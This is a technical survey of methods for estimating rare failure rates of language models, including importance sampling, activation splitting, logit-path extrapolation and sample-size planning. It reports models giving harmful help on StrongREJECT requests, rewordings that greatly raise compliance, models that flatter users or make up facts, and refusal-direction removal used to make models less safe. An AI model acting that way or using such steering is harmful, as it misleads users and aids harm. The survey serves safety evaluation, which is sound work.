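Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, and that both beat direct sampling. Two features of the comparison weaken the evidence for the first result.

Wu and Hilton's penalty, the Itakura–Saito loss, is infinite when an estimate is zero. A fitted formula avoids this by replacing each method's output x with ax^c + b, where a, b and c minimise the loss on other tokens. If a method returned only zeros, the formula would turn them all into the constant b.

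Always answering 1.1 in a million would give an average loss of 2.4 if the true rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, while an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The correction can therefore give a respectable score to a method that found nothing.

The other problem was that the public code for QLD handled a numerical tolerance wrongly. Parulekar and Liu found this error, and correcting it improved QLD's results. When they scored the methods' raw outputs with their own loss, QLD beat both search methods on average for all three models.

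### Ten times too high or ten times too low

The Shifted-Power Bregman loss of Parulekar and Liu avoids the need for a correction. For a true rate p and an estimate q, it is

p^(α−2) ∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The integral runs from the true rate to the estimate and sums the distance from the true rate, weighted by (t + ε)^(−α). This weight is largest near zero, so the penalty for low estimates grows as α increases. A small ε keeps the weight finite at zero. The factor in front of the integral keeps the penalty for a given relative error about the same at every true rate. An optional setting gives more weight to rarer events.

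At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive the same penalty. At α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. The table compares the penalties for a tenfold overestimate, a tenfold underestimate and an estimate of zero. Its ranges cover true rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, using Parulekar and Liu's values of ε.

| Scoring rule | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Zero |
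|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Log error | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 1.4 | 6.7 | infinite |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30 to 3,400 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 3,000 to 30 million |

Squared relative error is the least suitable of these for safety, because a method that always estimates zero never scores worse than 1. Yang and colleagues rejected it partly for this reason. Their own measure is the log error that 95% of runs stay within. An estimate of zero has infinite log error, so a method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs gets an infinite score.

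The best answer for an unsure forecaster also depends on α. If a forecaster thinks a rate is equally likely to be 1 in a billion or 1 in 100,000, the answer with the lowest expected loss is 1 in 10 million at α = 1.5 and 1 in 200,000 at α = 2. A developer who chooses α = 2 is asking for estimates that lean high whenever the evidence is unclear.

The penalty for an estimate of zero is finite, but its size depends mainly on ε, which the scorer chooses. At α = 2, halving ε almost doubles the penalty. A single estimate of zero for a token with a rate of one in a million adds about 12,000 to the average loss over 256 tokens, so one bad estimate can determine the score for a whole distribution.

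### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's own estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (here "activation splitting"), uses activations and follows the step-by-step approach of RARETRAP, which moved gradually towards prompts with very long answers. It scores each activation vector by the rare token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so when the score reaches zero, no other token has a higher logit.

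The method starts with 2,000 activation vectors from real inputs. It keeps the 40% with the highest scores and copies them until there are 2,000 again. It changes each copy in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would bring the score below the current cut-off. It repeats this process, raising the cut-off each round until it reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. Estimating a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

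Choosing the random steps requires a probability distribution over activations. Parulekar and Liu assume that each whitened component independently follows a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The gradient of this distribution guides the steps towards plausible activations. The method therefore estimates the token's rate under the assumed distribution, which may differ from its rate on real inputs. Some of the activations may not correspond to any input.

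The assumed distribution matters most for the hexadecimal inputs. With a normal distribution, the estimates for 11 of 12 test tokens were at least a thousand times too low. With the Student-t distribution used in the main experiments, only one was, and with a version that lets all the components be extreme together, none were. Checks found no sign that using too few random steps caused the large underestimates.

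Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this mismatch in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They split partly written answers to a fixed prompt and draw every token from the original model, so their estimates are exactly unbiased.

Repeated runs of activation splitting give similar estimates even when those estimates are wrong, so a developer could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy. Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 tokens. The typical standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 orders of magnitude, while the standard deviation of the errors across tokens was 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and distribution. QLD showed the same pattern.

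### The winner changes with the scoring rule

The table gives average losses over the eight distributions. Lower is better, but only figures with the same α are comparable.

| Model | α | Independent-token search | Metropolis–Hastings search | QLD | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
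| 1 layer | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

When high and low estimates are penalized equally, activation splitting performs best for all three models, clearly for two and narrowly for the third. When the same estimates are scored with low ones penalized more heavily, QLD performs best for all three. QLD benefits from this change because its errors are mostly estimates that are too high, whereas activation splitting's estimates are sometimes far too low.

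The near tie for the two-layer model comes from the hexadecimal inputs alone. Without them, the average at α = 1.5 would be 19 for activation splitting and 52 for QLD. On the four distributions that Parulekar and Liu did not use during development, activation splitting beat QLD in 10 of 12 comparisons at this setting.

The advantage of activation splitting over QLD also depends on how rare the token is. Among two-layer tokens with fewer than 20 occurrences in the reference count, the loss at α = 1.5 was 18 for activation splitting and 108 for QLD. Among those with at least 2,000 occurrences, a rate above about 1 in 2 million, the loss was 89 for activation splitting and 15 for QLD. Parulekar and Liu therefore don't claim that their method is better at every level of rarity.

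The losses can be converted into rough log errors. For the one-layer model on the "colon" distribution, activation splitting's loss of 6.2 at α = 1.5 implies an average log error of at most 1.4. If nearly all of QLD's estimates were too high, its loss of 5.3 at α = 2 implies an average log error of 2.3 to 2.7, meaning the estimates were typically 200 to 550 times too high. The Gumbel-tail forecast also tends to overestimate, but for different reasons.

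An overestimate of this size helps avoid false reassurance but may be too large to act on. If a developer's limit is one failure in a million and the true rate is one in 100 million, an estimate 500 times too high would lead the developer to reject the model wrongly.

Always guessing 1 in 10 million would give a lower average loss in this test than any of the methods. That guess is never off by more than a factor of 100, so at α = 1.5 its loss never exceeds 16.2, and it would average about 4.6 if the true rates were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. The best average in the table is 17. A few very large errors raise the methods' averages, and the guess relies on knowing the range of the true rates, which nobody would know for a new failure. Even so, a method can do better than the others on this benchmark and still get the order of magnitude wrong.

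Another limit is that activation splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD. Based on the numbers of operations that Parulekar and Liu report for the two-layer model, estimating one token's rate by activation splitting takes about 1/500 as much computation as the 4.3-billion-input count. But the count gives the rates of all tokens at once, and estimating all 256 tokens of a distribution by activation splitting takes roughly half as much computation.

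### Other work on the same problem

Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Cao and colleagues that makes estimation in Wu and Hilton's setting more efficient. Other recent methods are for random answers to fixed prompts instead of random inputs. Angell and colleagues, for example, use importance sampling with models steered towards harmful answers.

The Alignment Research Center has also tried to estimate rare outputs without sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed non-linear function. They describe the distribution of each layer's activations by its cumulants, which are the means, the covariances and higher-order measures of departure from a normal distribution. They then use formulas to compute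 each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method estimated average outputs more accurately than sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases with a squared error more than 100 times smaller. Its advantage in estimating the probabilities of extreme outputs grew as those outputs became rarer. However, these networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs. Training gives the weights a structure that the approximation does not assume, and Wu and colleagues have not shown that the method works for trained language models.

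## Estimates checked by repeated sampling of fixed prompts

When a researcher fixes the prompt, whether the model fails depends only on the random sampling of its output. The researcher then estimates the prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single query produces the failure. The share of failures among thousands of outputs can serve as the reference rate. Three methods from 2026 estimate this probability by sampling from a less safe version of the model, in which the failure is common, and calculating the original model's probability from the results. The first reweights the outputs, the second extrapolates along a line, and the third does both with one batch of outputs.

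### Reweighting the outputs of a steered model

Angell and colleagues first showed that checking a single answer per request can greatly understate how many harmful requests a model will sometimes help with. They gave five open models 313 requests for harmful help from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B always chose the most probable next token, each gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled outputs per request, Llama gave harmful help at least once on 74% of the requests and Qwen on 64%.

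To avoid drawing 10,000 outputs every time, they use importance sampling. Wu and Hilton had applied it to random inputs, but here it applies to outputs. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes output x, let q(x) be the probability that the less safe version writes it, and let h(x) be 1 if a judge model marks the output as harmful and 0 otherwise. From k outputs of the less safe version, the estimate is

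(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The expected value of each term is the sum of q(x) · h(x) · p(x)/q(x) over all possible outputs. The q(x) cancels and leaves the sum of h(x) · p(x), which is the original model's failure probability. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of sampled outputs, as long as the less safe version gives some probability to every harmful output the original can produce.

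The less safe version comes from activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. To find a direction associated with refusing, Angell and colleagues subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They then remove part of each activation's component along that direction. Removing more makes harmful outputs more common, but it also moves the steered model further from the original and makes the weights p/q more uneven.

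Two adjustments limit the weights. The first mixes a share of the original model's probabilities into every token choice. The second uses the steered model for only the first few tokens and the original model for the rest, where the ratio of the two probabilities is exactly 1. Mixing guarantees that no possible output has zero probability, but it limits the weights only loosely. With a share of one half, each token can still double the weight, so the limit over 100 tokens is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

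The steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point are chosen in a trial on a tenth of the requests and then used for all of them.

Estimates from 1,000 outputs per request generally agreed with counts from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times, such as estimating probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. In a second experiment, they estimated how often two models flatter the user or make up facts when asked harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

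The reference counts are too imprecise to confirm that the estimates are accurate for rare failures. When the probability of failure is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 outputs contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison also excludes every request with no failures in its sample, which is about 82% of the requests for Olmo 3 7B. It therefore could not show whether the steered estimate was far too high for any of those requests.

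The same exclusion can make good estimates look too low. A request with a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 outputs. If it does, the request enters the comparison with a reference rate of at least 1 in 10,000, so a perfect estimate looks at least ten times too low.

### An outside test of the steered estimates

Liu and colleagues compared this method with their own on individual StrongREJECT prompts. They gave each method 1,024 outputs, averaged five runs, and used counts from 10,000 outputs as reference values. For Llama 3.1 8B, the steered estimate was 31% too low on disinformation, 44% too low on harassment, and 2.3 times too high on illegal goods.

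The steering in this test seems to have been poor. The steered model gave harmful help in 2.3% of its disinformation outputs, compared with 2.6% for the original, so steering had not made the failure more common. Reweighting can then only add noise. Counting failures in 1,024 outputs of the original would typically have given an estimate within 20% of the true rate for both disinformation and harassment. The result shows the risk of choosing the less safe version badly, but it is weaker evidence about how the method performs at its best.

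Liu and colleagues also tested the method on a rarer event, where it could help more. They estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, continues a given opening in a toxic way. About a million outputs gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Over 40 runs of 14,336 outputs each, the steered estimate averaged 35% above the reference rate. Single runs varied so much that chance could easily produce an excess of this size, even without the uncertainty in the reference rate, which is based on only 13 failures.

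About 11% of the importance sampling runs returned zero, whereas direct sampling with the same number of outputs would return zero about 84% of the time. A developer with a single importance sampling run would still have had about an 11% chance of concluding that the failure never happens.

### Rewordings and unseen queries

Because the estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could study how much a rate depends on a query's exact wording. They had Grok-3 reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated probability of giving harmful help was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. For a question about making someone feel inferior, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1 in 670.

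Some of this difference comes from selection, because the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. Fresh outputs from the original models show that most of the difference is real. Llama gave harmful help at least once in 100 outputs per query on 11% of a sample of original requests and on 61% of their worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

The smallest estimates are harder to trust. Counting failures in repeated samples can't check a probability of 5 in a trillion, and the estimate could be that low just because the steered model missed the ways the original model is most likely to fail.

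The rate depends so much on wording that an accurate estimate for one prompt is little help in predicting the rate for the next person, who words the same request differently. Angell and colleagues therefore forecast worst-query risk from many rewordings in the 30/70 test described earlier. That test was easier than their term "unseen queries" suggests. They split the rewordings at random, so each of the 309 requests almost certainly had rewordings on both sides of the split. The elicitation probabilities on both sides also came from importance sampling, so the test would not have revealed an error that affected all the estimates in the same way.

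A Gumbel-tail forecast could also use these estimates as its elicitation probabilities, but any large overestimates would then tend to be among the ten highest scores.

### Extending a line between two models

Logit-path extrapolation also uses a less safe version of the model but doesn't reweight its outputs. It mixes the logits of the two models at every token, using the same operation that Goodfire had used to make rare behaviours visible:

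mixed logits = w · original + (1 − w) · less safe.

The outputs come from the less safe model at w = 0 and from the original at w = 1. A researcher measures the failure rate at several values of w where failures are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to w = 1. If the rate is 10% at w = 0.5 and 1% at w = 0.6, the forecast falls tenfold with each further step of 0.1, reaching one in a million for the original model. A slope 10% too shallow over the last four steps would make the forecast 2.5 times too high.

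One test of logit-path extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B and a version of that model with its refusal direction removed. The researchers started with 200 harmful prompts and kept those on which the original model never complied in 100 outputs. They then drew 100,000 outputs per prompt and divided the prompts into those with at least one compliant answer and those with none. The task was to predict which group each prompt belonged to using far fewer outputs. Logit-path extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs.

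The score measures only how well the estimates rank prompts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group receives a higher estimate than one from the second, so it would not change if every estimate were a thousand times too low. The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but only a simple version that drew every output from the fully unsafe model. Angell and colleagues use mixing, switching and a search over settings to avoid the uneven weights that come from sampling this way.

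### Why the line bends

The logarithm of the failure rate p may not change linearly with w. For a failure that depends on one choice between two tokens, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), change linearly instead. When p is small, the log-odds are almost the same as log p. When p is large, log p rises more slowly than the log-odds because a probability cannot exceed 1. A line that starts where failures are very common is therefore too shallow, and its forecast for the original model is too high.

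In the two-token case, this error grows with the failure rate at the starting point. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, and the researcher extends a line with exactly the right slope at the starting point. If 1% of outputs fail at that point, the forecast is 6% too high. If 10% fail, it is 2.3 times too high, and if 30% fail, it is 17 times too high. The fits for logit-path extrapolation included every setting with a failure rate below 50%, so some of their points lay in the range where the line bends.

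Their stopping rule probably also raises the forecast. They moved towards the original model until they reached a setting with no failures, and left that setting out of the fit. With 100 outputs per setting, the smallest rate that can enter the fit is 1%. If the true rate at some setting is 0.5%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one output fails, and the measured rate is then at least twice the true rate. Such points raise the lower end of the fitted line and make it shallower.

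With longer outputs, which contain many token choices, the curve can bend either way. No formula predicts the direction, so only a comparison with counted rates can show how accurate the line is.

### A slope from one batch of failures

Reichherzer and colleagues made such a comparison. Their method, ALE ("amplify, locate, estimate"), replaces the measurements at several settings with one. They work with two versions of Qwen3-8B: M, before some extra training towards secure code, and N, after it. For each possible next token u, let d(u) be log p_M(u) − log p_N(u), which measures how much the training reduced that token's probability. They sample from

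log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α · d(u) − log Z_α,

where Z_α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, and setting it to 0 gives M. Positive values go beyond M and make the suppressed failure more common than it ever was.

They first fitted a line through four settings chosen by eye. This took 4,096 outputs and gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of the counted rates for both M and N. Counting those rates had taken roughly 87 times as many outputs. But they had chosen the settings after seeing where the results formed a straight line, and they acknowledge that part of the success was luck.

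ALE chooses an amplification setting without checking any outputs for failures. It measures how far the amplified model has moved from M by averaging log(p_α/p_M) over the amplified model's outputs. If amplification changed only how often the model fails, this average would level off at −log of M's failure rate once nearly every output failed. But amplification also changes which failing outputs the model writes, so the final level is too high and the failure rate calculated from it is too low. ALE therefore uses the way the average changes with the setting only to find the range where the failure rate is still rising steadily, and measures at the upper end of that range.

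The remaining step is to find the slope from a single setting. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. Dividing its derivative by P(α) gives the slope of log P(α), which equals the average, over failing outputs, of the rate at which each output's log-probability changes with α. Reichherzer and colleagues call this rate the output's score. To calculate it from the token probabilities, a program takes d for each token in the output, subtracts the average of d over all tokens the model could have written at that point, and adds up the differences.

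If a share P* of the outputs at setting α* fail and their mean score is s, the estimate for any other setting β is

P(β) = P* · exp((β − α*) · s).

One test case is a function that should compare two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed. If their mean score were 1.5, the estimate would be about 1 in 7,000 for M and 1 in 32,000 for N. Small errors in the slope matter, because a mean score 10% too low would raise the estimate for N by a factor of 2.3.

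The same 1,024 outputs also give an importance-sampling estimate, which weights each failure by p_β/p_α*. This estimate can be accurate even if the line isn't straight, but only if the batch contains the kinds of failure that account for most of the failure rate at β.

### How close the estimates came

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the estimates with direct counts for 41 targets, where a target is one version of the model on one task. The model had to complete a short expression in 29 targets and write a whole function in the other 12. The function tasks came from the CWEval benchmark, which runs the code to test whether it works and is secure. The estimate from the score slope was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 targets.

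The table compares three estimates. The first uses the score slope, the second reweights the same batch, and the third reweights a batch from a setting chosen by a trial like that of Angell and colleagues. Median error is the factor by which a typical estimate is too high or too low. Bias, as before, is the geometric mean of the estimate divided by the count, and spread is the factor by which these ratios typically differ from that mean.

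| Tasks | Estimate | Median error | Bias | Spread | Outputs checked for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expressions | Score slope | 1.36 | 0.91 | 1.78 | 14,300 |
| Short expressions | Reweighting, same batch | 1.35 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 14,300 |
| Short expressions | Reweighting, setting from trial | 1.19 | 0.85 | 1.32 | 56,100 |
| Whole functions | Score slope | 1.39 | 1.21 | 2.36 | 7,200 |
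| Whole functions | Reweighting, same batch | 1.30 | 0.78 | 6.25 | 7,200 |
| Whole functions | Reweighting, setting from trial | 1.42 | 0.52 | 4.10 | 20,700 |

The typical errors are small for all three, and much smaller than those of the forecasts in earlier sections, which had to predict behavior on queries nobody had tested. Some of the error comes from random variation in the failure counts used to calculate the reference rates. A reference rate based on five failures, the minimum for inclusion, has a 95% interval from about a third of the measured rate to 2.3 times it.

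The methods differ in how large their errors can be. Reweighting with a trial was the most accurate method on short expressions, where the failure takes essentially one form. On whole functions, both reweighted estimates varied widely and were too low on average.

ALE reduces the amount of checking needed but samples almost as many outputs. For the short expressions, it drew 50,200 outputs, including those in its scan, compared with 56,100 for the method with a trial. Reducing checking matters most when recognising a failure takes expensive human or machine judgement. The saving was modest in these tests because a program did the checking.

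Reichherzer and colleagues directly compared a line fitted to four settings with logit-path extrapolation. With 1,024 checked outputs for each method, the line's median error on 32 short-expression targets was 2.11, compared with 1.35 for the score slope. This is the best evidence on the size of the line's errors, which the ranking test could not measure, although the study used a different pair of models and its own rule for choosing the settings.

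The score slope depends heavily on the setting used to produce the batch. When the researchers moved that setting one unit of α closer to saturation, where almost every output fails, all 35 targets still received an estimate, but the estimates shifted upwards and only six were within a factor of three. At the settings that worked best for reweighting, the score slope's median error was a factor of 134.

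One task showed the same problem without any deliberate change. The scan chose a setting where 698 of 1,024 outputs failed, and the estimates from the score slope were 10.8 and 71 times too high for the two model versions. The two-token calculation, starting from the same 68% failure rate, predicts overestimates of 9 and 44 times, so the bend near saturation explains most of the error. ALE now gives no estimate if more than half of the batch fails. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after drawing the reference for this task and left the task out of the 41 targets, so the count of 37 successes slightly overstates how well the method works.

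They also trained some versions of the model towards failure, but only to check the scan. Of the six versions in that check, three had learned to write the insecure line and three to avoid it. The relation between distance from M and failure rate was similar for all six. The 41 targets had been trained towards secure code, so the accuracy figures apply to failures that training had suppressed, not to failures it had implanted.

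### Failures that the less safe model does not produce

A commenter on logit-path extrapolation pointed out that two models may fail in different ways. Suppose the failure is insulting the user, and the original model calls the user a buffoon once in 100,000 outputs and a numbskull once in a million. The less safe model often says "numbskull" but is no more likely than the original to say "buffoon". Mixing in the less safe model makes only "numbskull" more common, so extrapolating back to the original model gives a failure rate of one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

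Reweighting is still unbiased in this case, but any single estimate can be far off. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 outputs from the less safe model. In 99% of batches, "buffoon" never appears, and the estimate is about 1 in a million, which is 11 times too low. In the other 1%, it appears once. Because both models are equally likely to say it, its weight is 1, and that single output raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, which is 91 times too high.

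The whole-function tests of Reichherzer and colleagues produced both underestimates and overestimates. For each target they calculated coverage, the share of failing programs in the direct count that also appeared among the amplified failures. On an encryption task with a true failure rate of about 1 in 8,000, coverage was zero because none of the 21 failing programs in the direct count appeared in the amplified batches. Reweighting gave about 1/77 of the true rate with ALE's batch and about 1/63 with the batch from the trial. For another target with zero coverage, reweighting gave 11 times the true rate, because a rare failure happened to appear once and accounted for nearly the whole estimate.

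The task for that second target was to convert a settings file from one format to another, and the insecure solution uses a loader that can run code hidden in the file. Training had taught the model to use a safe loader. The few failing solutions that remained in the count all used the safe loader but did not handle the error that a malicious file causes, so they failed the benchmark's security test without opening the security hole it is meant to detect. Reversing the training brings back the dangerous loader, which is a different fault from the one counted.

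The score slope's estimates were much closer on these two targets, at 1.31 and 0.86 times the counted rates. Reichherzer and colleagues conclude that the slope avoids reweighting's largest errors. But it is calculated from the same failures, so it contains no more information about the missing kind of failure.

The score slope's success in the encryption task looks like two errors cancelling out. If reweighting correctly estimated the rate of the failures in the batch, the score slope overestimated that rate about a hundredfold, which happened to make up for the failures missing from the batch. The same batch supports this reading, because its score slope was five times too high for the earlier version of the model, where coverage was 90%. The batch also came from a setting where 30% of outputs failed, and a line fitted in such a setting tends to be too shallow. For a still later version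 of the file-conversion model, the errors did not cancel, and the score slope gave about one eighth of the counted rate.

Making failures more common does not ensure that a sample includes the ones that contribute most to the estimate. In another experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues moved the setting used for reweighting further from the original, by three units of α. The median error was still only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was too low by a factor of 283. The new batch was missing a single output that had supplied 99% of that estimate at a slightly milder setting.

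A change in the definition of failure can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues used Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often a model writes stories above a certain toxicity score, and the estimate was 3% too high. When they lowered the threshold to include milder stories and reused the same outputs, the estimate was 58% too low, because the steered model had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The better versions of their own method, which samples only from the original model, were off by only a few percent.

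Yang and colleagues try to reduce under-coverage, their term for missing important failures, by training the less safe model to make the event more likely. They limit the training when a few outputs start to account for most of the estimate. The training needs no examples of the failure, which are hard to find when the failure is rare. On the small model GPT-2, with 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of runs came within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true rate for events rarer than one in 10 million. The rates of those events, such as the appearance of a particular token, can be verified independently, which is usually not possible for harmful answers.

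Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, edit whole outputs step by step towards extreme scores, without a second model. But Yang and colleagues found that this approach never reached events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

### Which way the estimates err

Reweighting needs a less safe model that produces all the important kinds of failure reasonably often, and the probabilities that both models assign to each output. Its estimate tends to be too low in a typical run and far too high in an occasional one. All four bias figures for reweighting are below 1, which fits this pattern. Averaging many runs would remove the bias in theory, but a developer who could do enough runs to catch the missing failures might as well count them directly.

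Forecasts made by extending a line through several settings are too high when the line starts near saturation, and too low when the less safe model doesn't produce a kind of failure that the original model does. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line all the way to the original model. The ranking test did not measure bias, so nobody knows which error is more common on harmful requests.

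The score slope also assumes straightness, and it depends on the training having acted on the failure in question. Its bias is small, at 0.91 on short expressions and 1.21 on whole functions, but the whole-function average combines overestimates for most targets with an eightfold underestimate for one.

The more dangerous error for a developer is an estimate that is too low because the batch is missing a kind of failure, since nothing in the batch reveals the gap. Coverage would reveal it, but calculating coverage requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace. ALE reports the reweighted estimate next to the score slope as a check. The two differed by a factor of 100 in the encryption task, which would have been a clear warning, but by only a factor of three in the later version of the file-conversion task, where both were far too low.

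## How many queries, outputs and models a test needs

A direct count would reveal a missing kind of failure, and its cost is easy to calculate. If a failure has probability p and a researcher draws N independent outputs, the estimated rate has a standard error of about √(p/N). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, e = 1/√(pN), so the count needs

N ≈ 1/(p·e²)

outputs. For a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a relative error of 30%, that is about 110,000 outputs, which would contain about 11 failures.

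| True rate | Outputs for 100% error | Outputs for 30% error | Outputs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.1 million | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 11 million | 100 million |

*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), a study that uses chess, derives the 100% column by finding the number of outputs at which the error equals the estimate. With that many outputs, the chance of seeing no failure is still 37%.

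Testing a system in parts does not always reduce the number of tests needed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which concerns the risk of agents that act in several steps, notes that a system that fails only when all its components fail can take as many tests to certify through its components as it does as a whole, when nothing is known about how the component failures depend on each other.

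The more accurate the forecasts are, the more precise the reference rate must be. An error of 30% is only 0.13 on the log scale, which hardly matters for a forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of ten. It matters more for Reichherzer and colleagues' estimates, which were off by a median factor of about 1.4. Two of their reference rates, based on 5 failures in 50,000 outputs and 8 in 100,000, have relative errors of 45% and 35%.

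A smaller direct count would have revealed little, since 30 of 49 targets showed no failures in 1,024 outputs each. Using amplified batches of 256 checked outputs, the method gave estimates within a factor of three of the full count for 39 of the same 49 targets. With batches of 64, it did so for 35. These figures exclude the unchecked outputs needed to choose the method's setting.

### Finding a rare trigger

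If a trigger appears in a share q of queries, an evaluation set of m queries misses it with probability (1 − q)^m. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 3/q queries, by the same calculation as the 3/N rule. For a trigger that appears in 1 query out of 100,000, that is about 300,000 queries.

A good Gumbel-tail forecast needs more than one triggered query, because the other nine points in the fit would still come from ordinary queries. A 95% chance of at least ten triggered queries takes about 15.7/q queries, or 1.6 million. With that many queries, a simple count would give the trigger's share to within about 25%, so extrapolation doesn't reduce the number of queries needed.

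*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* gives the example of a prompt type that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A deployment of ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred of them, but an evaluation set of a million has only a 1% chance of containing any. The set would need 300 million prompts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

### More queries or more outputs per query

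A forecaster that has to sample outputs can use a fixed budget to sample many queries or many outputs per query. With k outputs, a query whose elicitation probability is 1/k shows no failures about 37% of the time, and one whose probability is a tenth of that shows none about 90% of the time. Sampling more outputs per query makes smaller probabilities easier to detect, but leaves fewer queries in which to find the large ones.

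Suppose one query in 10 has an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in 10,000, one in 100 has at least 1 in 100, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10. Each time the queries become ten times rarer, −log p halves, so the elicitation scores follow the straight line that the Gumbel-tail forecast assumes. If that line holds for all queries, the average failure rate is about 1 in 1,750. The table shows three ways to allocate 100,000 outputs.

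| Queries × outputs | Queries with at least one failure | Chance that ten queries fail, as the fit requires | Relative error of the average failure rate | Chance of including a 1-in-100,000 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 6 | 6% | 133% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 × 100 | 19 | 99% | 44% | 1% |
| 100,000 × 1 | 57 | no fit possible | 13% | 63% |

Sampling 100 outputs for each of 1,000 queries is much better than sampling 1,000 outputs for each of 100 queries, for every purpose in the table. The tenth most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of only about 1 in 10,000, so even 1,000 outputs usually contain no failures. Sampling one output per query gives the best estimate of the average rate, but every estimated elicitation probability is then 0 or 1, and the score is infinite at both values.

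When the probability of a failure varies between queries, a fixed total number of outputs gives a better estimate of the average rate if it is spread over more queries. With m queries and k outputs each, the variance of the estimated average is V/m + W/(mk), where V is the variance of the elicitation probabilities p and W is the average of p(1 − p). Fixing the total number of outputs, mk, fixes the second term, so only more queries can reduce the variance. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs per request for their reference counts, or about 3.1 million per model. That was the right split for checking estimates on individual requests, but it would be a poor one for estimating how often a model fails across all the requests people make.

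Choosing the highest estimates also pushes a forecast up. In the 1,000 × 100 split, about ten queries fail exactly once and get an estimate of 0.01, but their true probabilities average about 0.006. The error is modest here because the most dangerous queries fail often enough to measure, but it is much larger when all the probabilities are far below 1/k, as in the earlier case of a uniform failure.

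### Ways to save outputs

The repeated-sampling experiment by Jones and colleagues used one million to five million outputs per case. They suggest reducing the number of outputs through adaptive stopping, which ends sampling early for queries that are unlikely to be among the most dangerous.

Sampling only until a failure estimate settles can miss rare failures, because the estimate can settle on the wrong value. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes this stopping rule and reports that estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. A query that fails with probability 1 in 10,000 has a 99.5% chance of showing no failures in 50 outputs, which leaves its estimate at zero. Even a query that fails with probability 0.01, which belongs in the top ten of the example, has an 82% chance of showing no failures in 20 outputs.

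Neyman allocation, a standard formula from survey statistics, has the same weakness. It gives each query a share of the outputs proportional to the standard deviation of its results. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes a short pilot to estimate the standard deviations, followed by a main round that uses them. A query that never fails in the pilot has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it gets no outputs in the main round.

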